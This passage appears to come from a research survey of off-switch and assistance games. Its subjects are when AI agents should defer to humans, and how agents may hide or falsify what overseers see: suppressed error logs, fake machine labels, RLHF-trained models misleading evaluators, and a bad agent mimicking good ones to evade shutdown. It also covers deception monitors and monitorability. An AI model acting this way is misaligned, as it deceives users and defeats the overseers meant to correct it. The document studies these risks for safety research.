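Suppose the user can see only the first digit of her version number. If it is 2, she allows the code, because it always works on that version. If it is 1, she stops the code, because running either type loses on average. Given these responses, the agent should always wait. With type A, waiting adds 3 to the sum over the six cells, while running the code adds 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. With type B, waiting adds 3 and running the code adds 1. Always waiting therefore gives an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

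If she can see the full number, her best policy is to stop the code on 1.0 and allow it on 1.1 and 2.0. With type B, the agent still waits, and the code runs in exactly the two cells where it works. With type A, she would stop the code on 1.0 and allow it on 1.1, when she should do the opposite, so waiting contributes only −2 + 3 = 1. Running the code at once still contributes 2, so the agent no longer waits. The expected payoff rises to (2 + 6)/6 = 4/3.

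So the user's extra information raises the pair's payoff, and the agent asks her half as often. If a designer made the agent always wait, the user would still gain from seeing the full number, but the payoff would rise only from 1 to 7/6.

Taking information away from the agent can also make it ask the human less often. In another of their examples, an agent offers to fix all the bugs in a user's code but might introduce new ones. The user is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. There are few, some or many bugs, each with probability 1/3.

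| User | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An agent that can distinguish all three levels waits if there are few or some bugs and goes ahead if there are many. When it waits, a novice allows the fix and an expert stops it, so the fix happens exactly when it helps, and the expected payoff is 11/6. If the agent can't tell "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few bugs. It then wrongly fixes an expert's code when there are some bugs, and the expected payoff falls to 10/6. Limiting what this agent can see makes it less deferential, halving how often it waits, and leaves the user worse off.

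### New sets of states

The cause is easiest to see if each payoff table is treated as a grid, with the human's observations as rows and the agent's as columns. If the agent acts after a given observation, the action goes through in that whole column. If it switches itself off, the action goes through nowhere in the column. If it waits, the action goes through in the rows where the human says yes, and these rows are the same in every column where the agent waits because she can't tell the columns apart. An optimal pair lets the action go through in the best set of cells that these rules allow.

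Better information splits a row or a column in two, which makes new sets possible, but the rules don't favour sets that involve more waiting. When the user sees only the first digit, she has to treat rows 1.0 and 1.1 the same way. Once she sees the full number, she and the agent can run the code everywhere except in the −5 cell. That set includes the whole type A column, so the agent has to act there without asking. In the bug-fixing game, splitting "some" from "many" makes the perfect set possible, which requires the agent to wait in one more column.

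The rules also make optimal pairs hard to find. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any policy pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete. Finding an optimal pair is therefore NP-hard, so no known method finds one quickly for every large game. They show this by turning a known hard problem into an off-switch game. The problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. In the game, the human and the agent each see one point. Acting pays off if the points are linked and is disastrous if they are the same point, so the players do best by dividing the points well and each taking one group.

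Choosing both policies together is hard, but if the human's policy is fixed, the agent can quickly compute its best reply, one observation at a time. Real users and agents are therefore more likely to settle on a workable pair of policies than on an optimal one, and the theorems cover only optimal pairs.

### Why object to an agent that doesn't wait?

In the File Deletion game, the agent that runs legacy code without asking gets the user a payoff of 7/4 instead of 1. If the payoff is really hers, it is hard to see why she would object.

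Garber and colleagues give two answers. The first is that understanding when agents have an incentive to avoid shutdown is useful, whether or not shutdown would be good. The second is that the payoff function may not capture everything the human wants. They describe it as the function closest to what she acts to maximise, and note that most payoff formalisms can't express some complex preferences. An agent that avoids shutdown to maximise such a function might therefore be acting against her wider interests.

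The second answer is reasonable, but it also makes the original off-switch theorem less reassuring, because the theorem relies on the same common payoff as the case against the agent that doesn't wait. If that payoff leaves out something the human cares about, it undermines both that case and the reassurance from a proof that waiting maximises the payoff.

A better reason to want the agent to wait is that its model may be wrong in a way the user would notice. Suppose running legacy code on version 2.0 deletes the wrong folder, for a payoff of −20. The user knows this, but the agent believes the payoff is −1. If the agent follows the policy that is best by its own figures, the average payoff is (3 − 20 + 5)/4 = −3, even if the user answers every question about modern code correctly. If it always waits, she stops everything and the payoff is 0.

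Always waiting lowers the payoff by 3/4 when the agent's figures are right and raises it by 3 when they are wrong in this way. It is the better rule if the chance of such an error is above 20%, or above about 3% if the true loss were 100. A rule against ever running legacy code would do better still, with a payoff of 5/4 in every case, but a designer would have to know in advance which of the agent's beliefs to distrust.

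An agent that weighted a possible error properly would include it in its own calculation, so the case for waiting depends on errors that the agent's model leaves out, like the sign error in Carey's games. Nayebi starts from the partially observable game but gives the agent separate utilities for safety, so its deference doesn't have to come from the common payoff.

In the model, "not waiting" covers both acting without permission and disabling the off switch. Running a deletion script without asking seems much less serious than disabling a switch, especially if the user can still interrupt the script. A game with a single decision can't represent this difference, because nothing is left to interrupt once the agent has acted. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, since different circumstances may call for different shutdown behaviour. On that view, File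 Deletion could be a case where the agent needn't ask, and anyone alarmed by the agent's behaviour has to explain how it would carry over to cases with more at stake.

### What the examples assume

Garber and colleagues assume a single round, free feedback, a rational human and a prior that both players share. Freedman and Gleave had already questioned the first three assumptions in the original game. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, they suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. That fits the partially observable game well, because an agent there may wait after some observations and not after others.

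Tong relaxes the assumption of free feedback in a game where each side has private information. In the main example, a warehouse robot can tell that a shelf bracket is about to give way, but the operator can't. The robot can only go ahead or ask, and it doesn't know how much she would mind an accident. Going ahead lowers the payoff by 840 if she would mind, and asking lowers it by 100. Under the best joint policy, the robot asks about a dangerous retrieval if the probability that she would mind exceeds 100/840, or about 12%, and never asks about a safe one. Tong also lets the game run for many rounds, but an action in one round doesn't affect the physical situation in the next. The harder case, in which one action changes what the agent can do later, remains open.

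The shared prior matters more than it may seem. Suppose the File Deletion user wrongly believes that nine in ten pieces of code are legacy code, and infers nothing from being asked. She then allows the code on 1.0 and stops it on 2.0, the reverse of what she should do. If the agent doesn't know about her mistake and follows its part of the optimal policy pair, modern code crashes every 1.0 machine it runs on, and the average payoff is (3 − 1 − 5)/4 = −3/4. With the same user, an agent that always waited would average (3 − 5)/4 = −1/2, so neither policy protects her from a wrong prior.

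Garber and colleagues also ask whether their examples are "natural", meaning whether similar situations arise often in the real world. In the File Deletion game, at least, small changes to the payoffs or probabilities don't affect which pair is optimal, because the best pair gets 7/4 and the next best gets 5/4. It also seems common for the right answer to depend on something only the agent has seen. The reversals, in which a better-informed human gets fewer questions or a less-informed agent asks fewer, need a more particular pattern of payoffs. One example of each is enough to prove that they can happen, but it doesn't show how often a designer should expect them.

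## What the human learns from messages and from being asked

In the File Deletion game, the agent cannot tell the user which code it has, but she can still learn something from being asked. If she knows that the agent runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code, she can infer from a question that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues therefore describe waiting as implicit communication. Waiting carries at most one bit, since the agent either waits or doesn't.

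In File Deletion, the user doesn't need the inference, because her version number alone leads her to the answers the best pair requires. The inference matters in the coin game from the previous section, where each player sees one coin and the action is worth 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. One optimal plan is for the agent to act on heads and ask on tails, and for the human to allow the action only if her own coin shows heads. To follow this plan, she has to infer from being asked that the agent's coin shows tails. If she ignored that, she would value the action at 1/2 whatever her coin showed and always allow it, and the expected payoff would fall from 3/4 to 1/2.

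### Adding messages

Garber and colleagues also study a version with "cheap talk", the game theory term for messages that don't affect the payoffs directly. After the human and the agent make their observations, they simultaneously send each other one message, then play as before. Extra messages never lower the payoff of the optimal pair, because the players can always ignore them. If the agent has at least as many messages as possible observations, it can report exactly what it saw. The human then knows everything the agent knows, so there is an optimal pair in which the agent always waits.

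File Deletion needs only two messages, "legacy" and "modern". Garber and colleagues don't work this case out, but suppose the agent always waits and truthfully reports the code type. The user then allows legacy code on 1.0 and modern code on 2.0, and the expected payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2. That is more than the 7/4 from running legacy code without asking, and as much as someone who saw everything could get.

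The user could also tell the agent her version and let it decide, which gives the same payoff of 2. In general, if the human can report everything she observes, there is an optimal pair in which the agent never waits. So letting the human decide has no payoff advantage. A designer who still prefers that arrangement can have it here without lowering the payoff, by giving the agent a way to report and requiring it to wait.

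Many agents can't report everything they have observed. A coding agent may have read a whole repository, while its user will read only a paragraph. Garber and colleagues show that a short report can make waiting less attractive. In their example, the human has four equally likely observations and the agent has three. The table below, which changes one of their numbers, gives each payoff multiplied by the probability of the agent's observation. The expected payoff is the sum over the cells where the action goes through, divided by 4.

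| Human's observation | Agent's first | Agent's second | Agent's third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the agent does best by always waiting. The human allows the action only in the bottom row, for a payoff of 30/4 = 7.5. With two messages, the agent uses one for its first observation and the other for its second, and waits after both. After its third observation, it acts without asking. The human can now also allow the action in the two cells worth 5, and the payoff rises to 39.5/4, or about 9.9. With three messages, the agent can report everything and again always waits.

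A question about the third observation would have to share a message with one of the others, and the human would then stop the cell worth 1.5. The first two observations can be as rare as one likes, provided the payoffs grow to match, so a single extra message can take the agent from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. (Garber and colleagues have 1 in place of 1.5. With that number, sharing a message costs nothing, so always waiting is still optimal and the example shows only a tie.)

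In another of their examples, letting the human send the agent one bit raises the share of cases in which the agent waits from 20% to 40%, and the payoff from 1 to 1.3. Without the bit, the agent avoids certain questions because she might approve an action that loses 30. The bit lets the agent recognize when she won't make that mistake, so it can safely ask.

### A human who ignores what the question reveals

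All of this assumes that the human works out what the agent's behaviour implies. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores those implications and allows the action if its average value is positive given her own observation, as if the agent's decision to ask had nothing to do with the state. This may be closer to how people behave. In experiments that Garber and colleagues cite, players who couldn't coordinate beforehand tended to reason only one or two steps about each other.

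The reversals from the previous section, where a better-informed human gets fewer questions and a less-informed agent asks fewer questions, still occur with this human. The humans in those examples give the same answers whether or not they draw the inference, so implicit communication can't fully explain the reversals.

What changes is the value of information. More information for the agent still never hurts, because her policy is fixed and the agent faces an ordinary decision problem. More information for her can lower the payoff. Suppose she sees a number, the agent sees a letter, all six combinations are equally likely, and the action is worth:

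| Number | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose first that she can tell only whether the number is 3. If it isn't, the action is worth 1/4 on average, so she allows it. The agent waits on A and switches itself off on B, and the expected payoff is (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. Now suppose she sees the exact number. If it is 2, the action is worth −1/2 on average, so she stops it. The agent's best reply is to wait on both letters, and the expected payoff falls to (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3. She is mistakenly guarding against the −3, which the agent was already avoiding by switching itself off. A human who understood this would keep allowing the action on 2 and lose nothing. An agent that shared the payoff and could choose what she sees would prefer to show her less.

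### The warehouse robot

In the examples so far, asking carries no penalty. Tong's warehouse example shows what can go wrong when it does and the human ignores what a question implies. Only the robot can tell whether a shelf bracket is sound. The operator may want a retrieval from a damaged shelf stopped or may want it to go ahead anyway, and the robot considers the two equally likely.

The actual operator is the first kind. If the bracket is damaged, the stack has a 70% chance of toppling, worth −1,000 to her, and the robot has a 20% chance of dropping the item, worth −700. The remaining outcome is worth 0, so the retrieval averages −840. With a sound bracket, it averages +430. The prior probability of damage is 0.30. As before, each question lowers the payoff by 100, while intervening does not lower it.

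By the operator's estimate, the retrieval is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. If she doesn't treat a question as evidence of damage, she will let the retrieval go ahead even when asked. The robot can predict that asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so it doesn't ask. The harmful retrieval then runs, even though the robot knew the bracket was damaged and the operator would have stopped the retrieval if she had known.

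Now suppose the operator and the robot both understand that the robot asks only about damaged shelves. A question then raises the operator's probability of damage from 30% to 100%, and she stops the retrieval. This rule gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per retrieval compared with never asking.

Under the credible rule, which is the best joint policy from the previous section, the robot asks if the probability that its operator would mind is above about 0.12. This threshold doesn't depend on how common damage is, because the question itself reveals the damage. An operator who ignores that evidence intervenes only if her prior probability of damage exceeds 430/(430 + 840), or about 0.34. Tong calls the region between the two rules a "slab" of avoidable harm. In it, the operator is likely enough to mind that a credible question would be worthwhile, but damage is too rare for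 her to intervene on her prior alone. The warehouse is just inside this region, with a 0.5 probability that the operator would mind and a 0.30 prior probability of damage.

The outcome changes abruptly at the edge of this region. An operator who put the probability of damage at 35% would value the retrieval at about −15 and stop it if asked. A robot that knew this would ask about damaged shelves but not sound ones, as it would under the credible rule. So an operator who slightly overestimates the danger can do better than one who estimates it correctly, by an average of 96 per retrieval.

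The failure also depends on the robot being unable to withdraw its own proposal, a restriction that isn't in Garber and colleagues' game. If the robot could withdraw it, it would often prevent the accident without any communication. If the bracket was damaged and the operator would allow everything, the robot would do better to cancel unless the retrieval was worth more than 840 to the kind of operator who doesn't mind. Tong has in mind a fixed, pretrained system with an added layer that decides only whether to ask. That may be a fair model of some systems, but giving the layer a "cancel" option seems like an obvious thing to try.

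### Repeated rounds and costly questions

The damage persists from one retrieval to the next, so the warehouse operator can learn about it by watching what happens. Stacks topple and items fall only when the bracket is damaged. Even the mildest result, a normal pick followed by some instability, is twice as likely with a damaged bracket and would raise her estimate of the chance of damage from 30% to 46%. One retrieval from the damaged shelf is therefore always enough to make her willing to intervene, but that retrieval has a 90% chance of ending in an accident.

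Learning takes longer when the evidence is weaker. Let L be the distance in log odds from her starting belief to her threshold. Let η be the average evidence from one harmful retrieval, in the same units, and M the most evidence any single outcome can provide. Tong proves that the expected number of harmful retrievals before she crosses the threshold is between L/η and (L + M)/η, if every outcome is possible with either kind of bracket.

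Suppose an accident worth −11,000 follows 20% of retrievals from a damaged shelf and 10% from a sound one, and every other retrieval is worth 1,700. The averages are still −840 and +430, but the operator now needs between 4 and 20 harmful retrievals, on average, before she would step in.

The robot can speed this up by asking about the damaged shelf even though the operator will allow the retrieval this time. Tong assumes that she understands the meaning of a question one round late. The first question reduces the payoff by 100 and doesn't stop the retrieval, but from the second round on she stops it whenever asked. With a discount factor of 0.9, this policy does better than never asking if the probability that she would mind exceeds about 13%, only slightly above the one-round threshold. Tong doesn't compare it with letting her learn from accidents, and the best policy over many rounds is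 unknown.

Tong also suggests making questions scarce so that they are informative, and charging for them is one way to do this. If asking were free and the operator allowed everything, the robot would lose nothing by asking about every shelf, and the operator would learn nothing from a question. At 100 per question, asking about a sound shelf is a waste, so an operator who considered why the robot had asked could infer that the bracket was probably damaged. But if the price is above 420, asking isn't worthwhile even under the credible rule, given a 50% chance that the operator minds. The warehouse would then be outside the region of avoidable harm, but only because preventing the accident would cost more than it was worth.

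### When both sides can see the danger

Tong's game takes its interface from *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an earlier model with full information. An agent chooses to act or ask, and a human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. The human can intervene only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee. The game runs for many rounds, and both players always know the current state.

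Overman and Bayati's main theorem concerns Markov potential games, in which a single shared function Φ tracks what either player gains by changing its own policy. The agent's value is Φ plus a term that depends only on the human's policy, and the human's value is Φ plus a term that depends only on the agent's. If the agent gains by switching from asking to acting in some state, the gain must come from Φ, because the human's policy hasn't changed. Φ is also part of the human's value, and the theorem assumes that her extra term doesn't fall when the agent asks less, so the switch can't make her worse off. The result is immediate if the two have identical rewards.

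This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. Its conclusion also holds in the warehouse, where the robot and the operator share the payoff, but it doesn't prevent the accident there. The operator will allow the retrieval anyway, so not asking raises the shared payoff by 100. The theorem holds the human's policy fixed when it compares acting with asking, but the accident in the warehouse results from the operator's policy of allowing the retrieval.

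The experiments address a different question, whether two parties can learn when to involve each other, and the results are encouraging. In one, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to cross a gridworld, then added lava. The agent kept its old route, but a separate layer learned when to ask, and a simulated human learned when to oversee. The human's corrections were random safe moves, yet the rate of safety violations fell from about 15% to zero.

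Overman and Bayati then built 144 simulated tool-use tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and used 30 for testing. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter language model separately for each role, including the human's. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

Each model received a description of the current situation, so the one in the human role didn't have to infer from a question that a step was risky. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026), another recent extension, also assumes a well-informed human, one who observes the true utilities. It shows that agents that would each wait for approval when alone may not do so in a group. Oversight is harder in the case Tong describes, where only the agent can see the danger.

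### What makes a question credible

A question can be credible without being perfectly reliable. Suppose the warehouse robot always asks about damaged shelves but sometimes asks about sound ones. If the probability of damage is 30%, the operator should stop the retrieval when asked, unless the robot also asks about more than 84% of sound shelves. If the probability is 5%, that limit falls to about 10%. False alarms therefore matter much more when the danger is rare, which is also when she is least likely to act without being asked.

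To apply this reasoning, she has to know how often the robot asks about sound shelves, and the robot has to know that she knows. If the robot follows the credible rule but she doesn't know about it, the question lowers their payoff by 100 and the accident still happens. If she believes the robot follows the rule but it asks about every shelf, she stops every retrieval, and the average payoff is −100 instead of the +49 they would get with no questions.

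Shared goals don't guarantee that the robot and the operator will arrive at the right rule. A robot that never asks and an operator who ignores questions are also in equilibrium, since neither can do better by changing alone. Garber and colleagues avoid this problem by studying only the best joint plan, and Tong assumes that the credible rule is common knowledge. In practice, someone would have to establish that knowledge, perhaps by training operators or by designing the interface to present questions as warnings.

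The operator also needs a reason to believe the robot, and in these models she has one because both receive the same payoff. Once anyone in the game has different payoffs, more communication can do harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an AI can publicly prove that a defender is strong. An attacker who sees no proof concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, so on average the defender is worse off than without the AI. A commitment to reveal nothing would avoid this. Without one, the AI has an incentive to disclose the defender's strength whenever it observes it, so the attacker can't treat its silence as uninformative. The signals in that example are verifiable, but the warehouse operator can't check the bracket. If the robot cared more about throughput than about her payoff, she could no longer take its silence to mean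 that the shelf was sound.

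## Agents that alter or falsify what the human sees

In the models so far, the human's observations come from the environment. The disk operator's indicator light may be wrong, but the agent can't tamper with it. Many real agents have more influence over what the human sees. A coding agent, for example, writes much of the log that its user reads, and she may use that log to decide whether to stop it.

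An agent might tamper with the evidence a human sees even if it wants exactly what she wants. In the previous section's example, a user misused an exact number she was shown, so an agent with the same payoff would have preferred to show her less. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) work out when this happens in general.

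### Interference by an agent with the same payoff

In these games, the human and the agent share a payoff that depends on preferences only the human knows. Each sees part of the state, and either one's actions can change both the state and what the other sees.

An action interferes with the human's observations if another available action would affect the state and the immediate payoff in the same way but give her a more informative observation. "More informative" means nearly what it does in Garber and colleagues' game, that the poorer observation is a garbling of the richer one. Turning off a camera to save power is not interference in this sense, because leaving it on would change the payoff.

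A shared payoff often leads the agent to reveal more to the human. Suppose the agent is installing a program on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and the payoff is 0. If the agent turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and the average payoff is 0.5. The best joint plan therefore has the agent turn logging on, which exposes its own failures.

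Emmons and colleagues prove that an agent with no private information never needs to interfere. As in Garber and colleagues' game, the human can always garble a fuller observation herself. She has to know when the agent would have interfered, but she can work this out because the agent has seen nothing that she hasn't.

### Hiding options to pass on information

An agent with private information may have to interfere with what the user sees in order to help her. Suppose a user lists the available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics processors, and installs one. Only the agent knows which versions are compatible with the rest of her software, and it can only remove versions from the list. A compatible version is worth 1 and an incompatible one 0. If three of the ten versions on the list are compatible, a user who picks at random from the full list gets 0.3 on average. If the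 agent removes the seven incompatible versions, she gets 1.

This is consistent with the rule that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker, because the shortened list combines what the agent knows with what the list showed, much as the report on the two coins did in Garber and colleagues' example. The user learns more from the shortened list than from the full one if she knows that the agent removes exactly the incompatible versions, but less if she knows only that some versions are missing. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that some optimal policy pair always avoids interference in that sense.

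The agent no longer has an incentive to remove versions if it can send messages that report everything it has seen. Emmons and colleagues doubt that such messages are enough in practice, since reading them takes time and people may misunderstand them. They suggest telling users when an assistant has interfered and letting them override it. That seems wise, because a user who sees only the shortened list can't notice if the agent is wrong about compatibility. The game omits this danger because its agent is never wrong about compatibility.

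### Faking a choice to learn a preference

An agent may also interfere to find out what the human wants. Suppose a user chooses between two computers for a job, and the agent will later choose one for her. She cares a lot about whether a machine uses graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary ones (CPUs), and a little about the brand of CPU. Today both machines use CPUs, each of a different brand. Getting her favourite brand now is worth 1, and getting her favourite kind of machine later is worth 10.

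If she picks her favourite brand, the agent learns nothing about the larger question. If it thinks both answers are equally likely, it guesses right half the time, for an average total of 1 + 5 = 6. If the agent instead labels one of today's machines as a GPU machine, her choice reveals which kind she prefers. She gets her favourite brand only half the time, but the average total rises to 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

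The agent has no private information here, so an optimal pair without interference must exist. In that pair, the user picks the left machine to signal "GPU" and the right one to signal "CPU", whatever their brands. Emmons and colleagues reasonably think that few people would do this. The incentive also disappears if the user and the agent can send each other messages, since the agent could ask. Emmons and colleagues reply that an agent with many decisions can't keep asking, but in this example one question would be enough.

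This agent shows its user something false, which is worse than leaving something out. If she found out, she would have good reason to distrust anything else it showed her, including the displays she uses to decide when to stop it. The payoff doesn't account for that loss of trust.

### Withholding detail from a human who makes mistakes

Even when neither side has private information, an agent may interfere because the human makes mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two options for a command. One is worth 0 and the other either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The agent can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that only identifies the better option.

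A softmax user makes more mistakes when less is at stake. With the summary, she values the better option at 4 and picks it 98% of the time, for an average of 3.928. With the manual, she picks the better option 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, for an average of 3.862. The agent therefore does better by withholding the manual.

In Emmons and colleagues' formula, the manual lowers the average because the user sometimes learns from it that little is at stake, and she then chooses carelessly. Their own explanation is different: a long manual is easier to misread. The summary gains less than 2%, and if the user were half as sensitive to payoffs, the manual would be better, at 3.71 against 3.52. A fully rational user would pick the better option either way, so the agent would have no reason to withhold anything.

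### How much to hide

When an agent hides things from a human, it also loses the benefit of what she knows about them. Emmons and colleagues measured this tradeoff in simulations with 30,000 trials per setting. The human chooses among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. She sees the first number of each and tends to pick a product where it is high. The agent sees the second number of some products and can hide products from her. Its best policy is to hide those with the lowest second numbers, treating any number it can't see as 0.5.

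When the human chose almost at random and the agent saw two of the second numbers, the agent did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her. As she became more rational, it no longer did best by hiding that many. An agent with no private information always did worse when it hid more products, and agents gained more from hiding products the more they knew.

For a human who always picks the best-looking product, one can calculate the average payoffs exactly:

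| Products hidden | Agent sees no second numbers | Agent sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

If the agent could tell her all five of the second numbers, the average would be 1.48. Hiding products is a crude way to communicate, and it is worth doing only when the agent has no better way.

### Training on what the evaluator sees

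These agents maximise the human's true payoff. Developers can't write that payoff down, so they often train language models on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to score well on it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the effects of RLHF when the people comparing outputs see only part of what happened.

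A run is everything that happens while the agent works, and G is the run's true value. The evaluator sees only part of the run, such as a log. She forms a belief about which run produced the log and judges the run by G_obs, the average of G under that belief. If a given run always produces the same log, then with unlimited comparisons RLHF selects the policy with the highest J_obs, the average of G_obs over the policy's runs. She would want the policy with the highest J, the average of G over those runs.

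Her judgment of a run can be too high, by E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), or too low, by E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures, each relative to the truly best policy:

- **Deceptive inflation**: the trained policy increases her average overestimate and looks better to her.
- **Overjustification**: the trained policy reduces her average underestimate but is really worse. Their example is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work. The supervisor ends up better informed, but there is no time left to plan what to do next.

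They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly the best, and wouldn't select the best one, the selected policy shows at least one of these failures. For any policy, J_obs equals J plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The selected policy has a higher J_obs than the best policy but a lower J, so it must have a higher average overestimate, a lower average underestimate, or both.

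In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has installed some graphics drivers, worth 1, and can try to install CUDA. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure subtracts another 1 (a penalty they leave unspecified in the general case). A hidden failure is therefore worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5 in total. Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there and that it hid a failure, so she values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

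| Policy | True average | Average as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, because an open failure looks like −4 and a hidden one looks like −2.

An evaluator who suspected a hidden failure more than five times in six would remove this incentive, but suspicion causes another problem. Suppose the CUDA installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a log without any mention of CUDA hides a failure, she values that log at −4.4. RLHF then selects the policy that tries the installation and logs any error, which has a true average value of −2.5, even though stopping is worth 1. This is overjustification, in which the agent does something harmful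 because the evaluator would suspect a hidden failure if it did nothing.

Lang and colleagues trained small simulated agents on this example, and the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the theory predicted. They also tried giving the learning system information about what the evaluator believed. In four test cases where ordinary RLHF always failed, this produced the best policy three times, once by what they call luck. It failed in the fourth, the case in the table, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The feedback therefore can't rule out a reward function that puts a very high value on success with errors suppressed.

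The analysis assumes that the evaluator doesn't know the agent's policy. If she knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J. Lang and colleagues also leave out anything the agent tells her directly, such as a false assurance that her investments are growing. *RLHS* (2025) adds that Lang and colleagues don't consider what happens to users who act on such a false impression after the conversation ends.

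### What later work found

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers and working programs, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations had become less convincing, so evaluators often said they were unsure. Evaluators can therefore approve wrong outputs and fail to approve correct ones.

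*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests whether a model's honesty depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The study compared an early and a late training version of OpenAI's o3. It gave each version the belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. On two tasks, one about keeping a promise and one about falsifying a log, the early version behaved much the same under both beliefs, but the late version was far more likely to be dishonest when it believed the grader would reward dishonesty.

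One response is to model what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an experiment in which people watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand because they thought it was grasping a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what those people believed could infer that they meant to reward grasping. Lang and Forré prove that such feedback determines what the evaluator values if her beliefs vary enough across the things she might see to separate the features she cares about. They concede that nobody can specify a real person's beliefs exactly, and suggest using AI models to approximate them.

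Another response is to add an observer. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) trains a monitor that reads everything the agent did and accuses it of deception, while a verifier checks the accusations. If the verifier is perfect and the penalty outweighs what the agent gains by deceiving, the agent is honest in every equilibrium. The result still holds with an imperfect verifier if its errors are too small to make a wrong accusation score better than a right one and the penalty is still large enough. In the CUDA table, hiding errors raises the apparent average by 1 and produces a hidden failure half the time, so a penalty above 2 per hidden failure is enough if the monitor catches them all. If it catches one in four, the penalty has to exceed 8.

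In tests with small language models on three kinds of task, the method reduced deception and outperformed the best alternatives, even when the monitor was weaker than the agent. But the proof assumes perfect observation by the monitor instead of the evaluator. It covers an agent that hides an error from the user's log, but not one that can also hide it from the monitor.

### An agent that wants something else

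Guarantees that assume a shared payoff do not protect against an agent that wants to keep running whether or not that is good for the operator. Suppose nine agents in ten are good and the tenth is bad. Leaving a good agent on is worth 10 to the operator, and leaving the bad one on is worth −50. The bad agent can copy everything the operator would see a good one do.

The human can't tell a good agent from a bad one, so she has to treat them alike. An agent left on is worth 10 to her if it is good, which has probability 0.9, and −50 if it is bad. Leaving it on is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, and switching it off is worth 0, so she never presses the switch, even when the agent is bad. If she could see which kind she had, she would switch off only the bad one and average 9.

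If the bad agent is worth −100 instead, leaving the agent on is worth 9 − 10 = −1. She switches off every agent, good or bad, and gets 0. The switch works perfectly in both cases, and she is vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, since she orders shutdown whenever that is better given her information. But she makes the same decision for a good agent as for a bad one. Watching for longer doesn't help. After a year of good behaviour, the chance that the agent is bad is still 10%, because a bad one would have behaved just as well.

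Even a weak check would help. If a test caught a bad agent with probability c and never accused a good one, leaving the agents that passed switched on would be worth 9 − 10(1 − c) in the second case. That is positive if the test catches more than one bad agent in ten. Such tests may be getting harder to build for frontier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor these models are weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

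### What counts as deception

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the agent's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that things she thinks 10% likely happen 10% of the time. On that view, the operator above isn't deceived, because she knows that exactly one agent in ten is bad.

Francis Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition in 2023 that gives a different answer. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an agent deceives someone about a proposition if

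1. it intentionally causes her decision;
2. she believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. the agent does not believe it.

The definition infers beliefs and intentions from behaviour. The human believes a proposition if she acts as though she had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently had she observed it to be false. The agent intends an outcome if it chose its policy to bring that outcome about, so that it would accept another policy if the outcome were certain anyway.

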